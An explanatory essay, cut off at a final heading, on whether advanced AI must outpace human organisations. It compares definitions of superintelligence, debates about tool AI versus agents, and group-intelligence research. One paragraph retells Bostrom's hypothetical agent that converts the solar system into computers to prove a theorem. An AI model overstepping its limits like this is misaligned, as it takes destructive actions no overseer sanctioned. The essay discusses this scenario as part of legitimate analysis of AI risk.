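# Would advanced AI necessarily outpace collective human problem-solving?

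## What does it mean to say that AI will outpace humanity?

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans across virtually all domains. Since the 1960s, some scientists and philosophers have forecast that machines will reach this level. Many of them compare the machine with one person. But people solve their hardest problems in laboratories, companies and scientific fields, using instruments, software and the written results of earlier generations. Both the groups and their tools improve. Whether AI must outpace these groups and their tools is a separate question from whether it will outpace a person.

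An AI system might find proofs better than any living number theorist and still fall short of number theory as a field, in which thousands of people have divided up the work, checked one another and published their results. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, shows how hard it can be to tell the two comparisons apart. Mathematicians sought a proof for 167 years. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released one he had produced with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and independent groups confirmed it the next day. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that he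 steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

Claude looks superhuman at this task compared with any one mathematician, but it is less clear whether it outpaced the field. Claude had learned from the field's literature, a mathematician chose the direction, and the checkers relied on a library of formal mathematics that other mathematicians had built. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, news emerged of a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI assistance. Mathematicians are still going through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

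### What counts as superintelligent

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine by comparison with an individual person, as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

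The philosopher Nick Bostrom at first set a similar bar. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community. Bostrom wrote that these groups can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects and they do worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term more loosely, by comparison with "the cognitive performance of humans", which could mean humans individually or collectively.

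The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, somewhat as people can do things that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that split into parallel parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. Bostrom thinks that each form could eventually produce the others, so a system strong in one of them could indirectly become able to do the same tasks as the others.

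People already have collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve problems as distinct from the ability of its members. A corporation, for example, can design every part of a smartphone, though no employee could do so alone. Bostrom reserves "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than current human groups, as AISafety.info points out, so no existing company or research field qualifies. By contrast, Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) covers a talk by the economist Glen Weyl, who holds that superintelligence has been here for thousands of years. AISafety.info also gives examples of the limits of large groups. No number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity.

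A newer definition compares AI with a large group of people rather than an individual. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) requires at least a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. The system should also need less time, by a factor of perhaps ten or more. Tens of thousands of experts is roughly the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. An AI system could meet Good's definition and still fall far short of this one.

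### Tools, agents and what AI can do now

AI systems differ in how much they leave to people. Tool AI does a bounded task when a person asks and leaves the larger goal to that person. For example, a biologist gives AlphaFold a protein's sequence, gets back a predicted shape and decides what to do with it. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by choosing its own actions. One OpenAI system found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In a more alarming example from Bostrom's book, retold in Understanding AI, an agent told to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware to finish the job. In the real proof, Alpöge chose the goal and approach, as a person does with a tool, while Claude worked out steps that he could not fully follow.

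By the end of 2026, AI had helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems in mathematics, most of them since September. Genewein and colleagues report that in other fields, AI systems have translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, improved circuits in production chips, and run tournaments between rival hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. They also conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. But Understanding AI raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems will still struggle to plan a wedding, and every definition of superintelligence above requires breadth as well as a high level of ability.

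### The standard argument

In outline, the argument that AI will outpace humanity has two premises and a conclusion.

1. AI will pass the human level.
2. From then on, AI will improve faster than people do.
3. So AI will leave humanity behind.

The usual support for premise 2 is recursive improvement, in which a system's gains in ability speed up its next gains. A modest example is an AI model that writes better training data for its successor, which can then write even better data.

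The philosopher David Chalmers worked the argument out in more detail in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He expects AI to arrive mainly because he thinks the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. The step to AI+ needs only a method of building AI that its makers can extend. For example, if machine learning produced a human-level system, a better learning algorithm would probably produce a more capable one.

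The explosion depends on the step from AI+ to AI++. Suppose that each generation of AI creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed amount, δ. After n generations the total gain is at least n × δ, which exceeds any threshold if n is large enough. This reasoning assumes what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers grants that this may fail. A gain of 10% in one generation might yield only 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If gains keep halving like this, intelligence never rises much more than a fifth above its starting level, however many generations follow.

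Bostrom expresses the same issue as a ratio. The rate at which intelligence grows equals optimisation power (roughly, the skilled effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's notes on the next chapter, reports Bostrom's view that optimisation power will probably rise during the process and recalcitrance will probably fall. The philosopher David Thorstad disagrees with both Chalmers and Bostrom. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he argues that the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

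### Three readings of "necessarily"

Someone who says that AI will necessarily outpace humanity could mean that it is logically necessary, that it is bound to happen if development continues, or only that it is likely.

The claim that advanced AI must outpace humanity is not a logical truth. The conclusion may follow from the premises, but the premises concern brains, algorithms and rates of growth, and could be false without contradiction. The claim is even false by definition if everything people build counts as part of the human side, because no AI system could then get ahead of humanity. Genewein and colleagues observe that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and then using it, but they reject this way of counting as contrary to the spirit of the term.

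Chalmers defends the conditional claim that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers is right to keep the list narrow, because the conclusion would be close to trivial if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater. Diminishing returns to intelligence therefore do not count as a defeater, but would show that a premise of the argument is wrong.

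Forecasts more often claim that AI is likely to outpace humanity than that it must. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderately fast takeoff looks likely and that a slow one remains possible. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–13 survey answered by 170 of 549 invited experts. Respondents were asked to suppose that a machine could already carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and then to estimate how soon machines would greatly surpass "every human in most professions". The median answer gave a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Among respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors, the thirty-year figure was 50%. The survey predates the present generation of AI. Its question also concerned individual humans, so even a perfectly calibrated answer would provide little evidence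 about organisations.

The readings require different evidence. A plausible scenario in which AI development continues and organised humanity keeps pace would refute the claim that AI will inevitably outpace humanity, but it could still be likely that AI will do so.

### From "a human" to "humanity"

Even people who accept that AI will surpass every individual dispute two steps in the standard argument. One is a change in which humans AI is compared with. Good's definition compares the machine with "any man however clever", but his conclusion is that machines will leave "the intelligence of man" behind. Chalmers likewise compares AI++ with the most intelligent human. A machine could surpass every individual without surpassing what people do together, so the argument needs another premise. That premise might be that groups of people with their tools can do nothing that such a machine cannot,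 or that the machine will soon improve enough to surpass groups as well.

The other disputed step treats human ability as fixed. Chalmers stipulates that the human baseline stays at "current human standards" and counts technologically extended minds, once they are intelligent enough, as a kind of AI+. Genewein and colleagues hold the experts' technology at its 2010 level because better tools and education would otherwise make human performance "a moving target". Both use a fixed baseline, meaning human standards at a particular date, rather than a moving baseline, which rises as people acquire better tools and organisation.

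The economist Robin Hanson argued against Chalmers that human intelligence would also grow without limit given enough time, since IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade and culture develops too. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that this pace is far too slow. Three centuries of rising scores would add some 90 points, and he saw little reason to expect cultural and economic development to raise a whole community's intelligence within centuries by anything close to the gap between a mouse and a human. His reply is a claim about rates of improvement, which evidence could overturn.

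Simple arithmetic shows how the two steps interact. Suppose, unrealistically, that a single number could express ability. The human-plus-tools system, meaning a group of people and the technology, records and institutions they work through, starts with H times the ability of AI. Each year AI's ability multiplies by a and the system's by h. If a is larger than h, AI catches up after log H ÷ log(a/h) years. If the system starts a thousand times ahead and doesn't improve while AI doubles every year, AI catches up in about ten years. If the system improves by half each year, AI takes about 24 years, and if the system also doubles, AI never catches up. The unit of comparison determines H, and h can differ from 1 only if the baseline is moving. Where people use AI as a tool, h also depends partly on a.

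## Should AI be compared with a person, an organisation, or people with their tools?

Many forecasts of superintelligence predict that AI will first reach human level and then surpass it. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012), for example, reviews evidence for a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. The phrase "human-level" suggests the abilities of one person. But organised groups of people exceeded those abilities long ago, so if exceeding them were the decisive step, people would already have taken it.

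### Are organisations already superhuman?

A company has goals, and economists routinely model companies as having preferences, as they do consumers. It reaches many of those goals far better than any individual could. It also invests in its own abilities by hiring analysts, buying computers and sometimes paying for AI research. The computers are as much a part of the company as the staff. A pharmacy chain that tracks millions of loyalty cards, for example, can work out what each shop should stock and charge, which no employee could do by hand. Anyone who accepts this description can conclude that superhuman intelligences already exist, that they are competing for computing power, and that some of them are probably unfriendly.

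One objection to comparing AI with an organisation is that organisations lack breadth. An oil company drills wells better than any individual, but it does not also write better novels or prove better theorems. Bostrom's early definition of superintelligence excluded companies partly for this reason. Another objection is that much of an organisation's thinking happens in human brains, which have familiar biases and are limited in size by the skull, while an AI system could fill a warehouse.

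Many organisations already own data centres. If a company's data centres count as part of the company, faster processors and larger memories help the company as well as the AI. The company's people remain a bottleneck, because a decision that needs the board's approval has to wait until the board meets.

Organisations are harder to defend on breadth. One defence counts only the skills an entity needs for its goals, which excuses an oil company's lack of musical talent but also makes a chess program, whose only goal is to win at chess, as broadly intelligent as anything could be. A better defence is that organisations can recruit. Genewein and colleagues credit a human collective with the best result that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the entire population could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size. By this measure, a group never does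 worse than its best member, so humanity composes music at least as well as its best composer. But the measure describes what people could do together under ideal management, which is much more than any company does, because no existing organisation can call on everyone and real groups often waste the talent they have.

### Where human power comes from

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Grace (2022) argues that humans are powerful mainly because they share their small discoveries and accumulate them. This challenges a common argument for worrying about superintelligence, which is that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent still would dominate humans.

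Grace compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. The intelligence of Alice and of everyone who lived between them produced much of what Bob enjoys. Bob's society also coordinates better, since he has banks and instant messaging, while Alice might attend an occasional trading meeting of several tribes. Even within one society, intelligence seems to bring little advantage, as today's geniuses live much like everybody else. An AI system with human-level intelligence and no access to society should therefore do about as well as Alice.

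The same reasoning applies to large projects. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century. A system that did the work of ten people would have added 0.01 per cent to the workforce. Grace concludes that nobody should expect an entity somewhat smarter than a person to make better weapons than a programme of that size.

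This argument is strong against a lone genius machine but weak against AI in general, because people can run many copies of an AI system. Genewein and colleagues say a single superintelligence could consist of millions of instances working in parallel. Grace accepts that AI systems could make great progress if their combined ability exceeded that of a large number of people.

Some achievements also depend more on the best individual's ability than on how many people contribute. Suppose mathematicians could grade problems by difficulty, and several people could solve problems at level 9 but nobody could solve one at level 10. Humanity as a whole could not solve a level 10 problem either. As Grace points out, the first AI to solve one would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, yet better than all mathematicians together. The Riemann hypothesis may be an example, given how long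 the whole field has worked on it. The gap between one person's ability and humanity's can therefore be small in number theory but enormous in bomb-building.

AI systems inherit human knowledge too. Grace thinks it plausible that they can get most of what they need by reading the internet, though people also get knowledge that isn't there by copying one another's habits, learning on the job, and using factories that embody their engineers' know-how. Her best guess is still that AI systems will easily do better than people at drawing on humanity's stock of information and at coordinating. If so, the importance of shared knowledge favours AI. Access to society may be the greater obstacle. What people get out of society depends on having a job, legal rights and someone who listens to them, and people may choose not to grant these to AI.

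Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, doubt that there was ever an individual standard to exceed. Human intelligence is already a property of groups, they argue, so it is unclear what "human scale" means. In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units rather than better brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let knowledge build up over generations, so nobody had to reconstruct it all. Writing, law and bureaucracy produced institutions that coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. Evans and colleagues call the Sumerian grain accounting system functionally more intelligent than the scribe who kept the accounts without understanding what they did for the wider economy.

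Evans and colleagues see the same pattern inside AI. Language models learn from the accumulated writing of human societies. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in text before answering, generate what they call a "society of thought", an internal debate in which several perspectives question and check one another. After experiments in which they prompted and amplified this debate, Evans and colleagues attribute the models' advantage on hard problems to it. They expect the next leap to come from "centaurs", groups of people and AI in which, for example, one person directs many agents or one AI system serves many people.

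If Evans and colleagues are right that intelligence is social, one brain and one machine are both arbitrary units to compare. But their claim doesn't imply that people will continue to matter within the collective, since a society of AI agents with no people in it would fit the claim equally well. They foresee eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. They say humans will remain in the loop, but their reason is largely about how institutions ought to work. They think no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself.

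### People who use AI as a tool

People also become more capable as their tools improve. Grace gives the example of an AI agent that makes pictures. It would be much faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person in late 2022 with AI image generators. If people always have a tool version of whatever an agent can do, the agent may never gain an overwhelming lead on important tasks. Grace argues that a small gap would make any loss of control slower and easier to prevent, though she does not claim that people with tools will win.

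She also lists three advantages that an agent might have over a person with a tool.

- There may be no equivalent tool, for instance if training a sufficiently capable system always produces an agent.
- An agent can fit every choice within a job to the final goal, whereas a tool that handles one part of the job has no information about that goal.
- A built-in ability is smoother to use than a separate device. People who are good at mental arithmetic do sums that others would not bother to get out a calculator for.

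Grace is unsure how much the first two matter. She thinks smoothness matters mostly in brief, unimportant tasks. Being quick at arithmetic may help someone save money on groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to fetch a calculator. She can therefore imagine a world in which people using tool AI do most of the large, one-off work, such as advanced science.

Agents have since taken on some of that work. OpenAI's system for the Linux kernel, for example, went from finding flaws to drafting repairs without a person passing results between stages. Smooth handovers probably matter more on large jobs than Grace supposed, because large jobs contain many small steps. If a project has ten thousand steps and a person takes one minute to pass each result to the next tool, the handovers alone take 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work.

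In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the idea of a race between people and AI. They deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. They consider intelligence ill-defined, especially when comparing species, and impossible to measure on a single scale. In their view, AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People have gained power through technology, with little change in their biology. Modern humans can alter the planet's climate, which by this measure makes them "superintelligent" compared with their pre-technological ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another technology that would add to human power.

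Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. They attribute the chess case to human slowness, and argue that few real-world tasks require superhuman speed. Where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor expect tasks like chess to be rare, and predict, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections.

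Chess is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's position than they acknowledge. A grandmaster who copies a program's moves adds nothing but plays exactly as well as the program, so the program is no better than "people acting with the help of AI". People who are free to adopt an AI system's answer can always match it, provided they know when to do so. Read this way, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim would remain true even if AI did all the thinking.

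The claim that people with AI tools can keep up with AI is more informative if the people contribute something or at least stay in charge, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect both. They predict that human work will shift towards specifying tasks and supervising AI, much as factory work shifted from manual labour towards monitoring machines. However, people could stay in charge without contributing, just as the majority shareholder of a drug company can control its laboratories without knowing any chemistry. Showing that people will keep power over AI would therefore not show that they can still improve its work.

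### Is superintelligence a meaningful idea?

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect much faster progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do, replied to their essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. On the point about measurement, the group argues that one mind can be clearly smarter than another even if intelligence has no single scale. It cites a 2017 parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues "prove" that no machine can ever be larger than a human. They claim that size has no single scale, since nobody can say whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person. Weight doesn't settle the question, they say, because a hot-air balloon might then have negative size. They add that a person standing on top of a train is surely larger than the train or the person alone. Yet a jumbo jet is larger than a human. Similarly, the group argues, there may be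 no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignores this will make bad predictions about both.

Even if intelligence is a vague quantity, it can still have clear cases. It can also be defined more precisely. Genewein and colleagues take inspiration from the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle simulate, giving simpler tasks more weight. The score is the sum over all tasks μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ), where V(μ) is the reward the agent can expect on the task and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, but in principle it places a tree shrew, Mozart and a pharmaceutical company on one scale. The difficulty of defining intelligence is therefore no reason to prefer one unit of comparison over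 another.

The parody is a weaker objection to the claim about people who use AI. The joke about the train works because a passenger on the roof barely changes the train's size. It is an open empirical question whether people change an AI system's results as little, and the answer may differ from task to task.

The AI Futures Project also denies that there is a fixed "human level" at which machines might stop. The best performer in a village of 100 will usually lose to the best in a city of a million. If ability followed a bell curve, they would typically stand about 2.5 and 4.9 standard deviations above the average. Tools and methods raise the best performance further, as steroids did in baseball. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the human standard moves, but they doubt that AI will leave people behind, because people absorb new technology. The AI Futures Project argues instead that if each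 record holder eventually loses to someone with more talent or better equipment, the present record is unlikely to be the limit, and a machine could pass it too.

### A human baseline that AI could beat

If the human baseline moves as people gain new tools, it needs some limit. Otherwise, people could match a superintelligence by first building one, the extreme case that Genewein and colleagues describe. That match would follow from the rules of the comparison, however little people could do unaided.

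Genewein and colleagues give the experts only ten years and 2010 technology, because they judge that such a group could not build a superintelligence and then use it to solve the problem. The history of AI partly supports this judgement, since the real field also started from 2010 technology and had not built a superintelligence by 2020. To count as a superintelligence, an AI system must also beat the experts on virtually every kind of task that matters to people. AlphaFold does not qualify because it is superhuman at only one.

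Comparing AI with human experts as of a fixed date, such as 2010, has drawbacks. Nobody can assemble the experts and take away everything invented since then, so people can only estimate how such a group would do. The estimate also becomes less informative about the present as time passes. A system that beats the experts of 2010 might still lose to the experts of 2030, who will have better AI tools. But a fixed date gives forecasters an unchanging target, so two who disagree about when AI will reach it are at least disagreeing about the same event.

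Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition called "human obsolescence", under which a system would count as superintelligent if it did virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of people. This definition needs no cut-off date, because the same AI appears on both sides of the comparison. They decided against it partly because it sets a higher bar, potentially a much higher one if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities far into the superintelligent range. They also think it could wrongly suggest that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add no cognitive work to a powerful system, they would still be needed to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile. That is a fair objection to the label, but the definition measures how much people add to what the AI can do alone, and employers and governments will want to know that.

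### Four tests

These arguments require at least four different tests. P(X) is how well X performs a given task within a given time and budget.

| Test | AI passes if | Practical question |
|---|---|---|
| AI against one person | P(AI) > P(person) | Should someone consult AI instead of a single expert? |
| AI against a group at a fixed baseline | P(AI) > P(group with 2010 technology) | How far has AI come since that date? |
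| AI agents against people with tool AI | P(agents) > P(people + tool AI) | Will an organisation that keeps people in charge lose to one that lets agents run things? |
| Marginal human contribution | P(people + AI) − P(AI) ≈ 0 | Is it worth keeping people on the job? |

Comparing AI with one person gives different results depending on who is chosen. Genewein and colleagues place human-level AI at roughly the median individual, while Good had in mind the cleverest. Breadth also matters, because no individual is an expert in everything. A system that matched an expert in each of a hundred fields would have a wider range of expertise than any individual, and Genewein and colleagues count it as a form of superintelligence, though one below their main threshold.

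OpenAI seems to set a more demanding standard. Tiwari (2026), in *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI*, reports that the company's policy report describes superintelligence as able to outperform the smartest humans even when AI assists them. This compares AI with people who have up-to-date tools, but "the smartest humans" does not necessarily include the organisations they work in.

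Whether agents outperform people who have tool AI depends on what counts as a tool. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as the work of a person using a tool, the human side was very strong, but if it counts as the work of an agent taking advice, the human side was one mathematician making suggestions. If people may use agents as freely as any other software, the comparison is between AI and people who have the same AI, and the question is how much people add to what the AI can do alone.

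A marginal human contribution of zero is the hardest of these results to reach on most tasks. Suppose people working with an agent can ignore it whenever their own tools would do better. Then P(people + AI) is at least as large as P(people + tool AI). If people add nothing to the agent, P(AI) equals P(people + AI), so P(AI) is also at least as large as P(people + tool AI). The reverse does not hold, because agents could beat people with tools and still do better with people's help. This assumes that people know when to trust the agent and when to overrule it, which real teams often get wrong.

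A machine does not necessarily have superhuman ability just because people can add nothing to its performance. People can't improve on a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly, but a careful child could play perfectly without it.

### One drug-discovery system, several verdicts

In drug discovery, the same system can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose several contestants, including a group of AI agents, each choose 100 existing drugs to try against a disease and score one point for each drug that works in laboratory tests. The scores below are invented.

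| Who chooses the drugs | Drugs that work |
|---|---|
| One pharmacologist | 4 |
| A company team of fifty with 2010 technology | 9 |
| AI agents alone | 15 |
| A present-day team using tool AI | 18 |
| The present-day team together with the AI agents | 21 |
| Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology and ten years | 30 |

The agents easily beat the lone pharmacologist, so a small charity that can afford only one consultant might do better to use AI. When the human baseline is fixed at 2010, the result depends on the size of the group. The agents beat the company team but do much worse than the whole research field. A journalist could report either result as AI against "human experts".

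The agents also find fewer useful drugs than the present-day team that uses AI as a tool, 15 compared with 18. Competition therefore gives a company no reason to replace its team with agents unless the agents are much cheaper. Adding people to the agents raises the total from 15 drugs to 21, and part of that gain might come from knowledge that no one has written down. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that much of what organisations know is tacit. For example, a chemist may remember that a promising compound kept failing in her laboratory, although nobody published the failures.

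Now suppose that a few years later the agents score 25 alone, the team with tool AI scores 22, and the team and agents together score 26. Agents now beat people with tools, and a company that insists on leaving the choice to its staff will fall behind. People still add one drug in a hundred. Whether that justifies paying a whole team depends on the drug's value, and a company might keep two or three specialists and let the others go. The agents have still not matched the research field of 2010. An AI system can therefore push most people out of a job before it meets Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, even on that one task.

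The choice of task affects the comparison as much as the choice of opponent. If the task is to get a treatment approved, and only people may recruit volunteers and apply for approval, then AI alone scores zero and the entire result counts as the human contribution, even if the people involved supplied no scientific ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the social costs of experiments, including drug trials, to limit how fast AI can gain new knowledge, and a limit of that kind would apply to a company with or without human scientists. Any measure of the human contribution therefore needs to separate what people add by thinking from what they add by doing steps that only people are legally allowed or trusted to do.

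The comparison also requires a definition of "AI alone". The agents in the example learned pharmacology from papers that people wrote, and they rely on laboratories that people built. If that counted as human help, no AI system would ever work alone. The useful comparison lets both sides draw on past contributions and measures what people add from now on.

The score of 30 for the research field of 2010 is the most speculative in the table, because it depends on tens of thousands of experts coordinating well. Pharmacologists work for rival companies, keep results from one another and sometimes test the same compound twice, so an actual field of that size might score much lower.

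## How do human organisations solve problems, and how fast are they improving?

Groups of people outperform individuals partly by sharing out the work. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of evidence about groups by AI Impacts, gives the examples of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one, and a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one of its staff. The therapists gain only from numbers, because each does the whole job, while the hospital also gains from specialisation. If a project draws on five fields that each take six years to learn, one person would need thirty years of study before starting, but five specialists would be ready after six.

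Specialisation works best when the parts of a job don't depend much on one another. A surgeon doesn't need to know how the laboratory tests blood, as long as the results are right. A novel is harder to divide among several writers, because a change to a character in chapter two can affect every later chapter.

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for about a century, and groups did better in most of the experiments that AI Impacts lists. In 1932 Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups succeeded much more often. Some of that advantage requires no teamwork. If one person in five can solve a puzzle alone, a group of four has a 59% chance of including such a person (1 − 0.8⁴). But members of Shaw's groups also caught each other's mistakes. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and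 the objection usually came from someone other than the person who made the suggestion.

Larger groups did not always do better. When Taylor and Faust set puzzles in the style of "twenty questions" in 1952, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better at solving crosswords but not at making them, possibly because solvers can tackle clues separately, whereas every word a setter chooses limits the rest. Experience of working together can also help, as in a 2015 study by McHaney and colleagues, where groups with a shared history detected deception better than newly formed ones.

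### Pooling judgements

Groups can also combine their members' opinions. Suppose that 11 people vote on a yes-or-no question and that each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are, and the probability of that is

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), summed over k from 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 11. The sum comes to about 75%. For 101 people, the same calculation gives about 98%. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The arithmetic can also work against a group. If each of the 101 people is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

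All these figures assume that people's errors are independent. Suppose instead that a false news report misleads everybody on one question in five, and that on the other questions each person has an independent 75% chance of being right. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.75), but the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many people vote.

Averages of numerical estimates have the same strength and weakness. In a 1924 experiment by Gordon, averages of several people's guesses at an object's weight were more accurate than individual guesses, and averages of larger groups were more accurate still. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so quadrupling the group halves it, but averaging does not reduce an error that everyone shares.

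Organisations find it hard to keep their members' errors independent, because colleagues often have similar training, read the same reports and want to please the same manager. Voting also only selects among answers that somebody has already proposed, so it can help a company choose between two drugs but not come up with new ones.

### Building on earlier work

People also learn from predecessors they never meet, which is why Grace attributes human power largely to shared knowledge. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that this accumulated knowledge explains much of what looks like individual cleverness. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe a society as a "collective brain". In their theory, as *Small steps for mankind* summarises it, inventors mostly bring together previously separate ideas rather than come up with ideas alone. *Eureka!*, a review of research on innovation, compares this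 build-up of improvements to a ratchet.

Groups can lose accumulated knowledge if people copy it badly. Suppose that making a boat takes twenty steps and that a learner picks up each step correctly 95% of the time. Only 36% of learners will get the whole method right (0.95²⁰). With 99% accuracy per step, 82% will. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* reports a computer simulation with an even sharper threshold. When social learning was already widespread, it evolved along with large brains under a wide range of conditions only if copying was more than about 85% accurate. When most individuals began by learning alone, the threshold rose to nearly 100%. The simulation was designed to make social learning hard to evolve, so these thresholds may be too high, but accurate copying was also the key to accumulating culture in earlier models.

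People have become much better at passing on knowledge. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, children in many hunter-gatherer societies learn by watching adults, who may slow down their movements to help. Many pastoralist societies teach more explicitly, and compulsory schooling emerged in response to the Industrial Revolution. These improvements, in organisation as well as in tools, took many generations.

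### Do groups have a general ability of their own?

If a group's ability depends on more than who belongs to it, the group might be able to improve without recruiting better people. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) examines whether groups that do well on one task tend to do well on others. Tests of individual intelligence rely on the fact that people show this pattern across mental tasks.

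In their first study, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, negotiated over limited resources and finally played draughts against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A single statistical factor, which the researchers named c, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next factor for only 18%. A group's c score correlated at 0.52 with its performance at draughts. Its members' average intelligence correlated at 0.18, too low to rule out chance with so few groups.

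The second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, produced a similar factor. Its final task was an architectural design problem, which 63 other people attempted alone. More intelligent people did better alone, but a group's average intelligence did not reliably predict its result, while its c score did. Groups scored higher on c when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when they shared speaking turns more equally.

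Woolley and colleagues suggest that a group's intelligence would be much easier to raise than an individual's, perhaps through better electronic collaboration tools. If they are right, organisations could improve a lot without cleverer staff. But a correlation between equal speaking time and group intelligence does not establish that a group would get better at solving problems if a manager made everybody speak for the same length of time.

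Later research has weakened the case for c. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on a separate task. This means c accounted for about 7% of the differences between groups (the square of the correlation), compared with 27% in Woolley and colleagues' draughts experiment. Most of the studies did not control for the intelligence of individual members. Rowe and colleagues also found almost no relationship between individual intelligence and group performance (0.06), but only five samples contributed to that estimate. According to *High-performing teams*, Graf-Drasch and colleagues concluded that a single factor fits only well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles. Planning and creative work, which are both a large part of research, seemed to require several separate abilities.

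Even a reliable c factor would only rank small groups against one another, and a top-ranked group of three could still know less chemistry than one chemist.

### What size costs

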